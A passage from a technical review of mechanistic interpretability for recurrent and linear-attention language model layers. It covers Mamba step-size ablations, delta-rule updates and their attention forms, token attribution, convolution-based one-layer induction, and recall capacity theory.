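Changing the step size moved the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The heads matter, but the signal used to identify them accounts for little of their effect.

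However, setting the input to zero in Mamba-2 leaves the learned bias in place, so the step size becomes constant rather than zero. The intervention therefore gives these heads RetNet's constant decay and a query-key matrix that varies only by a distance factor. The loss barely changed, which suggests that these heads hardly need an input-dependent decay for these predictions. This might not hold for the other heads, which make up more than 90% of the total. Also, within eight tokens of the start, there is little for any head to forget. The newline results are more informative because newlines occur throughout the documents. Jiang and Zhang pre-registered their main experiments but added this comparison later.

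In the original Mamba, the same experiment set the entire step size to zero, including the bias, so the channels wrote nothing. This raised the loss on the first eight tokens by 3.02 nats in the 130-million-parameter model, nearly as much as the 3.97 from suppressing the output. Setting the step size to its median raised the loss by only 0.30. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the loss rose by 1.71 with a step size of zero, 1.87 with the output suppressed and 0.39 with the median step size. For these tokens, having a nonzero step size seems to matter much more than varying it with the text. This was not the case for newlines in the larger model, where the median raised the loss by 3.03 and zero raised it by only 0.03.

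### Two sets of heads

Jiang and Zhang also selected an equally large set of Mamba-2 heads with the highest activation. This set shared only 11 heads with the specialists in the smaller model and 13 in the larger one. The next table gives the increase in loss from suppressing each set, minus the increase from suppressing random sets of the same size.

| Model and target | Specialists | Highest activation | Specialists, shared heads removed | Highest activation, shared heads removed |
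|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, first eight tokens | +0.81 | +3.22 | −1.11 | +2.01 |
| 1.3B, newlines | +1.76 | +8.24 | −1.29 | +3.53 |
| 2.7B, first eight tokens | +1.70 | +2.40 | +0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, newlines | +6.79 | +7.34 | +6.58 | +1.68 |

The second set mattered at least as much as the specialists in every row, and far more in the smaller model. Jiang and Zhang conclude that using one signal to find heads locates a circuit, but it may not be the only one.

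The last two columns make me less sure how general this is. In the smaller model, the specialists without the 11 shared heads did less damage than random heads, so their effect depended on the overlap. The same is true of the high-activation heads for the first eight tokens in the larger model. Only the larger model's newline predictions provide two sets that have no heads in common and both matter more than random heads. That one case is enough to show that a set found by one measurement need not be unique.

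The specialists are also important for retrieval. When Jiang and Zhang hid a fact in a text of 1,024 tokens, the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model retrieved it in all 30 trials, but it failed in every trial after they suppressed the specialists. Suppressing the same number of other heads with large step-size activations had no effect at this length. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model, both interventions reduced retrieval to zero, so the specialists were not the only channels that retrieval depended on.

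Jiang and Zhang suspect the difference arises because many channels in a Mamba-2 head share one step size, so the head has to respond to several kinds of boundary. To test whether coarser measurement alone could explain the difference, they randomly grouped the original Mamba's channels, up to 64 at a time. The share of specialists stayed at about 29 to 30%, compared with 5% in the similarly sized Mamba-2. Grouping alone therefore does not explain Mamba-2's lower share, though the models also differ in head dimension, state size and training data.

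### Amplifying one layer

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried to improve Mamba by changing activations they associate with the step size. They decomposed the parameters of the 130-million-parameter model and measured each layer's entropy, or how widely its computation was spread over the resulting components. Entropy peaked sharply at layer 20 of 24, which they interpret as a bottleneck.

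Within that layer, they computed effective attention matrices, averaged them, and used the result to weight the hidden states. They called the highest-variance parts of the activations delta-sensitive and checked their importance by removing them. This selected 668 of 768 subspaces. They multiplied a subspace by 5 if removing it reduced accuracy by more than 2%, and by 2 if the change was smaller.

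After the same procedure was applied to other models, without tuning for each task, performance rose by an average of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks. In the original 130-million-parameter model, accuracy rose from 84% to 92% at retrieving a hidden fact and from 66.7% to 76% at answering questions.

These gains are weak evidence for a narrow bottleneck, since amplifying 87% of the subspaces is nearly the same as amplifying the whole layer. The connection to the step size is also indirect, because activations can vary with the keys, the values or the existing state, and averaging the effective attention matrices across channels can cancel positive weights against negative ones.

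In their conference slides, Sunku Mohan and colleagues name the bias of the step size at layer 20 as the cause. The slides also describe low entropy as the sign of a bottleneck, but the paper identifies the layer by a peak in entropy, and the two seem incompatible. If the bias is the cause, the problem lies in the constant part of the step size, since the bias is the same for every token.

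## Delta-rule updates: when a write depends on what is already stored

Decay weakens the whole state, or whole coordinates of it, so it can't remove just the value stored under one key. The delta rule can, because the layer reads its state before writing to it:

S_t = S_(t-1) + β_t (v_t − S_(t-1) k_t) k_t^T

The vector S_(t-1) k_t is what the state already returns for the current key. The layer subtracts this from the current value v_t and writes only the difference, scaled by a write strength β_t. It computes β_t from the current token, usually as a number between 0 and 1. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber proposed this update for linear attention in 2021, in a layer now called DeltaNet. Their training method had to process tokens one at a time. Yang, Wang and colleagues found a way to process them in parallel in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024).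 They trained a DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters, which outperformed Mamba and gated linear attention.

For a key of length 1 and β_t = 1, reading the new state with k_t returns exactly v_t. If the old state already returned v_t, the difference is zero, so the layer writes nothing, whereas a plain linear attention head would add the value again. Yang and colleagues describe the update as one step of gradient descent on the squared error ½|S k_t − v_t|².

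With a key of length 2 and β_t = 1, each update would replace the error with one three times as large and of the opposite sign. A typical DeltaNet layer, as described in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026), therefore scales every query and key to length 1. The formulas below leave out the short convolutions and activation function that the layer applies to queries and keys before scaling them.

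### Why the transition is no longer diagonal

Collecting the terms that contain the old state gives

S_t = S_(t-1) (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) + β_t v_t k_t^T

The matrix in parentheses is the state transition. With decay alone, it would have nonzero entries only on its diagonal, but k_t k_t^T usually has entries elsewhere too, so a write can move stored content from one coordinate to another. For k_t = (0.6, 0.8) and β_t = 1, the rows of the transition are (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). A state of (3, 0) becomes (1.92, −1.44) before the layer adds the new value. The state now returns 0 for the key (0.6, 0.8), as intended, but its output for the key (1, 0) also drops from 3 to 1.92. A token therefore erases part of anything stored under a similar key, and leaves content unchanged only if its key is orthogonal to the token's.

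Two DeltaNet transitions commute only if their keys are parallel or orthogonal, or if one β is zero, so DeltaNet fails Rochau's test for layers with scalar masks.

### Decay, separate gates and separate keys

Later layers combine the delta rule with decay. In the table, D_t is a diagonal matrix with one decay per key coordinate, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

| Layer | The old state is multiplied by | New term |
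|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | a_t | v_t k_t^T |
| DeltaNet | I − β_t k_t k_t^T | β_t v_t k_t^T |
| Gated DeltaNet | a_t (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) | β_t v_t k_t^T |
| Kimi Delta Attention (in Kimi Linear) | D_t (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) | β_t v_t k_t^T |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | D_t (I − (b_t ∘ k_t) k_t^T) | (w_t ∘ v_t) k_t^T |
| RWKV-7 | D_t − κ_t (b_t ∘ κ_t)^T | v_t k̃_t^T |

Gated DeltaNet, from *Gated Delta Networks* (2024), can clear the whole state with a_t and edit a single association with β_t. But β_t sets both how much old content the layer erases and how much new content it writes. Hatamizadeh and colleagues separated the two in Gated DeltaNet-2, with an erase gate b_t for each key coordinate and a write gate w_t for each value coordinate. At 1.3 billion parameters, Gated DeltaNet-2 had the best overall results in their comparison with Mamba-2, Mamba-3, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention.

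RWKV-7 uses one key to remove stored values and another to write new ones (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*). It computes the removal key κ_t and the write key k̃_t from the same vector, but multiplies the coordinates by different factors for each key. The learned factors for the removal key range from about −5.3 to 9.4, so the two keys can point in very different directions. Entries in the RWKV-6 state can grow to thousands, while those in the RWKV-7 state generally stay stable.

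### Two exact ways to unroll the update

Unrolling the recurrence gave one natural table of weights for layers with only decay, but DeltaNet's recurrence can be unrolled into attention in two ways. Both give the layer's exact output, and both appear in Yang and colleagues' derivation of their training method.

The corrected-value form keeps the query-key scores of plain linear attention. Write u_t for everything that token t adds to the state under its key:

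u_t = β_t (v_t − S_(t-1) k_t)

The update is then S_t = S_(t-1) + u_t k_t^T, which is plain linear attention with u_t in place of v_t. Substituting the same expression for the earlier state gives

output at t = W_O × sum over j ≤ t of (k_j · q_t) u_j

u_j = β_j [v_j − sum over i < j of (k_i · k_j) u_i]

Each corrected value u_j depends on all the tokens before j, but it is the same for every later query.

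The altered-key form keeps the values instead. Token j writes β_j v_j k_j^T, and every later token multiplies this by its transition. The result is

output at t = W_O × sum over j ≤ t of β_j (k̂_tj · q_t) v_j

k̂_tj = (I − β_t k_t k_t^T) … (I − β_(j+1) k_(j+1) k_(j+1)^T) k_j

Here the value v_j depends only on its own token, while each later write changes the key under which the state holds it.

This example uses two tokens whose values are single numbers, and it leaves out W_O. The first token has key (1, 0) and value 3, and the second has key (0.6, 0.8) and value 5. Both have β = 1, and the query equals the first key. After token 1, the state is (3, 0). Reading it with the second key gives 1.8, so token 2 writes 5 − 1.8 = 3.2 under that key. The final state is (4.92, 2.56), and the output is 4.92. Plain linear attention would output 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.

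| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected-value form | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0.6 × 3.2 = 1.92 | 4.92 |
| Altered-key form | 0.64 × 3 = 1.92 | 0.6 × 5 = 3 | 4.92 |

The two forms give the same output but swap the two tokens' contributions. Token 2 adds 0.6 × 5 = 3 to the output for this query and removes 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08 of what token 1 had stored. The corrected-value form subtracts the 1.08 from token 2's contribution, and the altered-key form subtracts it from token 1's. Nothing in the layer's computation favours either form.

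Both forms extend to the gated layers. Gated DeltaNet has the same corrected-value scores as Mamba-2, while Kimi Delta Attention and Gated DeltaNet-2 have the same ones as gated linear attention. RWKV-7 needs two entries per token because it removes old content along b_t ∘ κ_t and writes the new value along k̃_t.

### Deleting a token

Skipping a token does not settle how much each token contributes. If the layer skips token 1 but processes token 2 as usual, the state is (3, 4) and the output falls by 1.92 to 3, which agrees with the altered-key form. If the layer skips token 2 instead, the output also falls by 1.92 to 3, which agrees with the corrected-value form. The two effects add up to 3.84, less than the full output of 4.92, so skipping tokens reproduces neither form as a whole.

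The general formula explains this. Skipping token j removes u_j k_j^T from the state at that point, and the later tokens then transform the difference. The output (before W_O) therefore changes by

(k̂_tj · q_t) u_j

which combines the altered key with the corrected value.

Reversing the order of the two tokens increases the disagreement. The key (0.6, 0.8) and value 5 come first and leave the state (3, 4). This state already returns 3 for the key (1, 0), so writing the other token doesn't change it, and the output is 3.

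| | Token with value 3 | Token with value 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected-value form | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Altered-key form | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Fall in output when the layer skips the token | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each form attributes the output entirely to a different token, but deleting either one changes nothing because the other alone would produce the same output. A researcher who finds a large weight in an effective attention matrix but sees no change after deleting the token has not necessarily made a mistake.

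More specific interventions do pick out one form. Setting a token's value to zero, while keeping its key and write strength, changes the output by exactly the amount in the altered-key form, because the token still erases what it erased before. To get the corrected-value form, one removes a token's write and holds all later corrections at their recorded values. "How much does this token contribute?" therefore has no unique answer in a delta-rule layer until one says what should stay the same when the token is gone. (All of these interventions act inside one layer and leave its other inputs unchanged.)

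Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had to make this choice in *DeltaTrace* for Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid model with Gated DeltaNet layers. They compare a run on the full prompt with a run in which an end-of-sequence marker replaces selected tokens, and divide the change in the response's log-probability among those tokens. Within a Gated DeltaNet layer, the changes can be counted in two orders, which give the same total but divide it differently, so they average the two divisions. Applying their equations to the first example, with both write strengths set to zero in the comparison run, gives the altered-key form in one order and the corrected-value form in the other. The average credits each token with 2.46.

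The average is only a convention, though a reasonable one. Liang and colleagues tested their method by masking the highest-ranked tokens first and measuring how quickly the response became less likely. The method did better than FlashTrace, an earlier method, on 9 of 13 tasks by one measure and on 12 by another. These tests evaluate rankings for the whole model, including its softmax layers, so they don't show that an equal split is right inside a recurrent layer.

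### A key-key circuit

The corrected-value form contains a product that the transformer analysis does not use:

k_i · k_j = x_i^T (W_K^T W_K) x_j

The matrix W_K^T W_K determines which tokens overwrite one another, so a DeltaNet head has a key-key circuit as well as a query-key and an output-value circuit. In a softmax head, W_K^T W_K has no such meaning, because stretching the keys and shrinking the queries to match changes this matrix without changing the attention scores. In a DeltaNet head, stretching the keys in one direction also changes what each write erases. Rotating the queries and keys together changes neither the head's output nor W_K^T W_K.

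With one later token, the effect of the key-key circuit is easy to see. Token 1's weight in the altered-key form is

β_1 [k_1 · q − β_2 (k_1 · k_2)(k_2 · q)]

The first term is the direct match between token 1's key and the query. The second is large when token 2's key resembles both. Each further write doubles the number of terms, so with ten writes after token 1, an expansion into circuits has 1,024 terms for a single pair of positions.

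The query-key matrix for a pair of positions is harder to describe under the delta rule than with decay alone. It has the form W_Q^T P W_K, where P is the product of the transitions between the two positions. When P is diagonal, a 64-dimensional head splits into 64 terms, each with a fixed query-key matrix. A delta-rule transition mixes the coordinates, so the same split gives 4,096 terms.

The delta-rule state also depends on the order of the writes. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* contrasts this with the plain linear state, which is the same for any order of the same keys and values. Order dependence is awkward for tabular data, whose rows often have no meaningful order. The paper also notes that the learned write strengths control how long DeltaNet remembers and can be too aggressive on texts much longer than those used in training.

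### Tracking a changing state

The non-diagonal transition makes the head harder to analyse, but it also allows computations that decay cannot perform. Suppose β can be as large as 2 and the key is (1, −1)/√2. At β = 2, the transition I − 2 k k^T has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it swaps the two coordinates and turns a state of (7, 0) into (0, 7), which no diagonal transition can do.

Swaps are a simple case of state tracking, which means keeping a record of something that each new token changes, such as which of five cups hides a ball. The order of the swaps matters. If the ball starts under cup 1, swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 moves it to cup 3, while the reverse order leaves it under cup 2. Transitions that commute have the same combined effect in either order, so they cannot represent this difference directly. The rotations in Mamba-3 commute, but they are enough for its odd-or-even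 counting task, where order does not matter.

Peng and colleagues prove that one RWKV-7 layer can determine whether a sequence of swaps among five objects returns every object to its original place. They also prove that four layers can recognise any regular language, meaning any set of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite number of states can identify by reading one symbol at a time.

Transformers and recurrent models with diagonal transitions can only solve problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those that fixed-depth circuits can solve. The five-object problem is among the hardest in another class, NC¹. The claim that RWKV-7 can solve problems that transformers can't therefore depends on the two classes being different, which is widely conjectured but unproven.

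The result for regular languages also needs a transition that copies one coordinate into another. DeltaNet cannot do this in one step because its transition is always symmetric, but RWKV-7 can, because b_t scales each coordinate separately. The first three layers look up recent tokens and convert blocks of state changes into sequences of swaps and copies, and the fourth layer multiplies these together. The lookup tables may need MLP layers whose width grows exponentially with the number of states.

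These proofs multiply the erase term by 2, but the released models multiply it by 1. Peng and colleagues point out that also halving the decay fixes this, because the whole transition is then half as large and the normalisation after the state removes the difference in scale. But their released models keep every decay above about 0.545, so they can't use a decay of one half. With the decay at that limit and the strongest possible erasure, a swap leaves about 8% of the content in its old coordinate. After ten swaps of the same pair, only about 58% is in the right place. A trained model may track states in some other way, but it can't use this construction exactly.

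They kept the narrower range because larger negative factors had made training unstable. The idea that such factors help with state tracking comes from *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024). *Gated Delta Networks* notes that letting β_t range up to 2 gives DeltaNet this ability, and Gated DeltaNet-2 optionally extends only the erase gate's range to 2.

Peng and colleagues measured how many layers different models needed to multiply out long sequences of group elements with more than 95% accuracy. This task generalises the swap problem. RWKV-7 tracked states better than transformers, Mamba and S4, but slightly worse than classical recurrent networks, which are harder to train in parallel.

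### What is left of the output-value circuit

DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention keep the output-value circuit W_O W_V, even though the delta rule subtracts old values from new ones. The altered-key form multiplies each value by a single number, so the output is still a weighted sum of the messages W_O W_V x_j, and these messages don't depend on the context.

The weights, however, can change sign. Before token 2 in the example, the key (1, 0) has a score of 0.2 for the query (0.2, 0.98). Token 2 alters that key and lowers its score to −0.34, even though both original keys match the query positively. An output-value circuit that copies tokens would then make token 1 less likely. In a plain linear head, one can check the signs of the query-key and output-value circuits together, but here the sign of the weight also depends on later writes.

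In the corrected-value form, each u_j is a weighted sum of v_j and earlier values, so it equals W_V times the same weighted sum of stream vectors. The message from position j is therefore the output-value circuit W_O W_V applied to a mixture of tokens. Suppose token 2 has a value of 5. If the state already returns 5 for its key, the token adds nothing, and if the state returns 8, the token writes −3. One can still tabulate W_O W_V by token, but the table describes what each token would write into an empty state at full strength.

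The newer layers change the circuit. Gated DeltaNet-2 multiplies each value coordinate by its write gate, so the message becomes W_O (w_j ∘ W_V x_j). No fixed matrix maps x_j to this message, but the message still depends only on the residual stream at position j, so in a one-layer model one could list it for every token.

In RWKV-7, every layer after the first blends its own value with the value the first layer computed at the same position, in proportions that vary by coordinate and token. An output-value analysis of any later layer must therefore also include the first layer's W_V.

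*Dual DeltaNet* (2026) introduces a delta rule on the value side of the state. If an update multiplies the old state from that side, a matrix that depends on later tokens comes between W_O and W_V. Later tokens would then change the messages that earlier tokens wrote, just as they change the keys in DeltaNet.

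## Short convolutions and output gates: induction inside one layer

A Mamba or RWKV block has other steps before and after the recurrence. Before the state update, a short convolution mixes each token with the few tokens before it, and Mamba then applies a nonlinear function. After the read, an output gate multiplies each coordinate of the result by a number computed from the current token. None of these steps appears in the masked-attention formula (L ∘ QK^T)V, and each changes the circuits. The convolution also lets a single layer perform induction, which normally takes a transformer two layers.

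### Sixteen query-key circuits instead of one

Mamba's convolution covers the current token and the three before it, with separate learned weights for each channel. Mamba-2 applies it to the projected queries, keys and values. If the vectors c_0 to c_3 hold the weights for the key channels, the key (before the nonlinear function) is

k_t = sum over s from 0 to 3 of diag(c_s) W_K x_(t-s)

The query has the same form with its own weights b_0 to b_3, so the score of position j for position t is

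sum over r and s from 0 to 3 of x_(t-r)^T [W_Q^T diag(b_r) diag(c_s) W_K] x_(j-s)

There are now sixteen query-key circuits, one for each pairing of a token near t with a token near j, and four output-value circuits. All of them are fixed matrices computable from the weights, so a convolution alone complicates the analysis less than a text-dependent decay does. But it changes how to interpret an effective attention matrix. A large weight on position j still means that the layer reads what it wrote there, but the weight may be large because of the token at j−1 or j−3.

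RWKV's version is the token shift, which Peng, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *Eagle and Finch*, compare to a convolution over two tokens. It replaces x_t with

x_t + μ ∘ (x_(t-1) − x_t)

where μ is a learned vector, different for the receptance, key, value and gate. This gives four query-key circuits and two output-value circuits. RWKV-6 computes the mixing proportions from the two tokens themselves, so its circuits vary with the tokens at both ends of the read.

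Mamba then applies the Swish function to the sum of the four tokens' contributions, which prevents a clean split into separate circuits. For example, if the current token contributes 2 to a channel and the previous token contributes −2, Swish of their sum is 0, but applying Swish to each and adding the results gives 1.76 − 0.24 = 1.52. The values pass through the same function, so the output-value circuit is no longer exact either. A message still depends only on a window of four tokens, but a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about 6 × 10^18 possible windows, too many to tabulate. RWKV-5 and RWKV-6 have no nonlinear function at this point.

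### A gate that depends on the reader

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes a Mamba block as two paths. One goes through the convolution and the state, and brings in information from earlier tokens. The other bypasses both and computes a gate g_t from the current token. The block multiplies the two results entry by entry before applying W_O. Leaving out the convolution and decay, the output is

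W_O (g_t ∘ S_t q_t) = sum over j ≤ t of (k_j · q_t) [W_O diag(g_t) W_V] x_j

With an output gate g_t, the output-value circuit is W_O diag(g_t) W_V, which depends on the token at the reading position t. Two positions that give token j the same score can therefore receive different vectors from it, whereas in a transformer they would receive the same one.

An output gate could remove errors such as "keep … in bay", which Elhage and colleagues found in softmax heads. Suppose "keep" writes a value of (1, 1), and W_O maps the first coordinate to "mind" and the second to "bay". A gate of (1, 0) at "in" and (0, 1) at "at" then produces "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", but not "keep … in bay" or "keep … at mind".

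If o_n is the n-th column of W_O and w_n the n-th row of W_V written as a column, the gated circuit splits into fixed parts of rank one:

W_O diag(g_t) W_V = sum over n of g_(t,n) o_n w_n^T

The query-key matrix splits in the same way under separate decays, except that the split there is over key coordinates instead of value coordinates. Both Mamba and RWKV-6 compute the gate with Swish, whose minimum is about −0.28, so the gate can also flip the sign of a part. The eigenvalue test for copying therefore has to be repeated for each reading token.

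Recording the gates and holding them fixed makes this step linear again. For 2,048 tokens and 1,536 channels, this requires storing about 3.1 million numbers per layer, an eighth of the number of attention weights in 12 softmax heads.

### Key from one token, value from the next

Induction needs the key at each position to describe the previous token. In a transformer, an earlier attention layer puts that information there, but a convolution can do it directly. Let the key channels use only the previous token and the query and value channels only the current one:

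k_j = W_K x_(j-1), v_j = W_V x_j, q_t = W_Q x_t

The output is then

sum over j ≤ t of (x_(j-1)^T W_K^T W_Q x_t) W_O W_V x_j

If the query-key circuit matches each token with itself and the output-value circuit copies, the layer finds earlier occurrences of the current token and returns the tokens that followed them. For the text A 6 B 3 A, the last token reads the state as follows:

| Position | Token | Key comes from | Value comes from | Match with the final A |
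|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | – | A | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | A | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | B | 6 | B | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | B | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | A | 3 | A | 0 |

The output is 6. In RWKV-5, this requires μ = 1 for the key and μ = 0 for the receptance and value. Peng, Goldstein and colleagues note that token shift makes single-layer induction heads possible. The original Mamba computes its keys and queries from the same convolved channels, so it needs two copies of each token. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) give the weights in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*. The convolution shifts one copy by one position and leaves the other in place. The key uses the shifted copy, and the query uses the unshifted one.

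A four-token window lets the layer look for an earlier occurrence of a pair of tokens rather than a single token, because the key can describe the two tokens before j and the query can describe the last two tokens of the text. Transformers can form induction heads of this kind too, but Olsson and colleagues note that these need more complex terms in the query-key circuit.

The construction also works without recurrence. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) mixed each token's key and value with those of the previous token in a softmax attention layer. One such layer learned induction perfectly, and faster than an ordinary two-layer transformer, while an ordinary one-layer transformer had difficulty learning it.

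Mamba-3 has no short convolution, but Lahoti and colleagues show that its two-token write is equivalent to a convolution of size two inside the recurrence. That convolution acts after each key is multiplied by its value, so the layer adds k_j v_j^T and k_(j-1) v_(j-1)^T to the state, but not k_(j-1) v_j^T, the product needed for induction. A Mamba-3 model would therefore have to rely on an earlier layer for the previous-token step, as a transformer does.

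### Locating the previous-token step in trained models

In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tested which mechanism models learn by training small two-layer models on associative recall. In this task, a text lists 32 key-value pairs and ends with one of the keys, and the model must give the matching value. The vocabulary had 8,192 tokens. They compared softmax attention, Mamba, DeltaNet, Based (which alternates short convolutions with linear attention) and three other attention-free designs, Hyena, H3 and BaseConv.

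To find where a model combines a key with its value, they replaced the relevant key in the text with another token, which made the correct answer unlikely. They then ran the model on the altered text, but at one position they replaced the activations between the two layers with those from the original text. If doing this at the value's position restores the answer, the first layer has already moved information about the key there, as in transformer induction. If doing it at the final query restores the answer, the first layer has already retrieved the answer. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer for models of width 256.

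| Model | Original text | Key replaced | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 29.9% |

H3 and BaseConv failed to learn the task. Attention and Based use two layers to perform it, while Mamba and DeltaNet complete it in the first. Tests of one-layer models confirmed this. Attention and Based failed with one layer, while Mamba reached 96.25% accuracy, compared with 91.25% with two layers.

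Intervening between layers can't show how Mamba's first layer does this, so Arora and colleagues varied the layer's convolution. Accuracy jumped when the window grew from one token to two, and Mamba never learned the task without a convolution. They also repeated the restoration at the convolution's output in the ten trained Mamba models that performed well enough to examine. In one model, the convolution moved information about the key to the value's position. In the other nine, it moved the information one position further, to the next key.

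For the text A 6 B 3, this means the layer stores the pair A and 6 when it reaches B, taking the key from two tokens back and the value from one token back. This is still induction, with the same two steps, but a researcher who looked for the key only at the value's position would miss it. Storing the pair at B requires a convolution window of at least three tokens, so models with a two-token window presumably store it at the value's position, as in the construction above.

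Arora and colleagues did not examine DeltaNet's layers internally in this way. Hyena also has a short convolution and performed poorly, so a short convolution is not enough by itself. Arora and colleagues also gave every model position embeddings by mistake. Without them, attention's accuracy fell from 100% to 5.62%, but the recurrent models generally did better.

### When the value is not next to the key

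A fixed window can't connect a key and a value that are far apart. Arora and colleagues therefore designed Associative Treecall, in which a random grammar generates tree-structured texts. Each query names a symbol and asks for its parent in the tree, which may be several tokens away. A comparable task in ordinary language is to say who ate the chicken after reading what several people had for dinner.

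Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at every width. It again retrieved the answer within one layer, while attention and Based used two. Without its convolution, Mamba still reached 93.4% at width 256, slightly above the 92.2% that Based reached with its convolutions intact. In the Mamba without a convolution, restoring the value's position recovered most of the performance, so this version had learned a transformer's two-layer mechanism.

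It is unclear why Mamba could learn two-layer induction here but not in associative recall. The tasks differ in the distance between key and value, but also in vocabulary, which has only 20 tokens in Associative Treecall. Some answers are also more likely than others under the grammar, so a model can partly guess. One-layer attention, which failed at associative recall, reached 74.69% here. When Arora and colleagues tested query-answer combinations left out of training, the best attention model's accuracy dropped from 95.62% to 68.12%. Mamba also generalised to some of these combinations, though less well.

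### The smallest Mamba that can recall

Koren and colleagues removed parts of a one-layer Mamba until it could no longer recall. Their task had 16 key-value pairs followed by several queries. Each row of the table also includes the removals in the rows above it, except that the last row reduces the window from four tokens to one instead of to two.

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No layer normalisation | 1.00 |
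| No decay | 1.00 |
| No output gate | 1.00 |
| No nonlinear function after the convolution | 1.00 |
| Convolution over two tokens instead of four | 1.00 |
| Convolution over one token | 0.06 |

An accuracy of 0.06 matches random choice among the 16 values in the text. The model still had information about which values had occurred, but not about which key each belonged to.

The smallest successful model is plain linear attention after a two-token convolution, so the formula for a linear head applies to it. One only has to replace each x_j with the pair ξ_j, which stacks x_(j-1) on top of x_j:

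output at t = V (sum over j ≤ t of ξ_j ξ_j^T) A ξ_t

Here A is the transposed query-key circuit and V is the output-value circuit, both extended to pairs of tokens and multiplied by the embedding matrices. If the model has learned the construction, A should connect only the earlier token of a stored pair with the current token of the query, and V should pass on only that pair's later token.

Koren and colleagues checked these products because the separate matrices are partly arbitrary, as in a softmax head. In trained linear models, the products had the predicted structure almost exactly, with entries close to zero elsewhere. The parts that should match and copy tokens were more complicated than the identity matrix. Koren and colleagues attribute this to the difference between keys and values in the task. The state looked random, but projecting it onto the vocabulary produced a table with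 large entries where the text had paired a key with a value.

This evidence is about models with a two-token window, which can't store a pair at the next key, so it is compatible with Arora and colleagues' finding that full Mamba models usually store pairs there.

### How much a state can recall

Koren and colleagues compare the state to a hash table, a data structure that computes an item's storage location from its key. The model compresses each token into far fewer dimensions than there are tokens in the vocabulary, adds the compressed key-value pairs together, and recovers a value approximately. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that some compression can map many orthogonal vectors into a much smaller space while keeping them nearly orthogonal.

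Let N be the number of key dimensions, D the embedding size, F the number of stored facts and U the vocabulary size. The correct token gets a score of about 1. Every other token gets a random score with a variance of about

(F + N) / (ND)

The part with F comes from the other facts in the state, and the part with N comes from overlaps between the embeddings of different tokens. The largest of U random scores is typically √(2 ln U) standard deviations above zero, and the correct token has to beat it. This gives

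probability of recall ≈ Φ(√(ND / (F + N)) − √(2 ln U))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With several queries per text, about 1.25 F replaces F. The product ND therefore has to grow in proportion to F log U.

For N = 16, D = 64, 16 facts and a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives 97%. Doubling the number of facts lowers this to 81%. Keeping 16 facts but using a vocabulary of 50,000 gives 84%, so making the vocabulary about 49 times as large lowers the result slightly less than doubling the number of facts.

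The number of facts can be much larger than N, even though only N keys can be orthogonal. With N = 64, D = 768 and 50,000 tokens, the formula gives a 50% chance of recall at about 2,200 facts. Interference is severe at that point, but the model only has to rank the correct token first, not recover its value exactly.

Koren and colleagues prove that no recurrent model can improve on this growth rate by more than a constant factor. Any such model that recalls reliably needs a state whose size, at fixed numerical precision, grows at least in proportion to F log U. Their construction needs a larger state to guarantee recall for every possible text instead of most texts, because √(ND) then has to grow as F log U.

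### From the linear model to the full one

The formula fitted trained linear models well. Koren and colleagues trained models with hundreds of combinations of N and D, and the models' accuracies fell close to a single curve. For each combination they reported the best of several training runs, because they wanted to measure what a model can store, not how reliably training finds the solution. With vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens and texts of up to 4,000 tokens, accuracy depended on vocabulary size more strongly than predicted, by a factor of 1.18 to 1.56.

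The full Mamba model, with its gate, decay and nonlinear functions, followed a curve of the same shape, but Koren and colleagues had to halve the factor in front of F to fit the data. So at a given size, the full model can store up to about twice as many facts as the linear theory predicts, and the theory doesn't explain which component is responsible. Koren and colleagues present the match as empirical evidence, and did not repeat their analysis of the circuit products on the full model.

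In pretrained Mamba-2 language models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, recall also fell as the prompt contained more facts. The largest model did best, but among the smaller ones, recall did not consistently improve with size. These results agree with the direction the theory predicts, but they do not test its formula.

The theory also extends to several layers and heads. For linear models, accuracy depended on N times the number of layers, so one layer with N = 12 did as well as four with N = 3. Heads that share queries and keys but have separate values, as in Mamba-2, recall as well as one large head. Sharing values makes recall worse, which matches the higher perplexity Dao and Gu found for that design. Separate queries, keys and values for every head improve recall but need more parameters.

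A single linear layer fails when the same key occurs with several values and the model must return the latest, because the layer stores all the values under that key. With two values per key, its accuracy is about one half. Adding a second layer solves the problem. According to Koren and colleagues, the first layer reads the value already stored for the key, and the second writes the difference between the new value and the old one. Together, two plain linear layers can do what a delta-rule layer does in one update.

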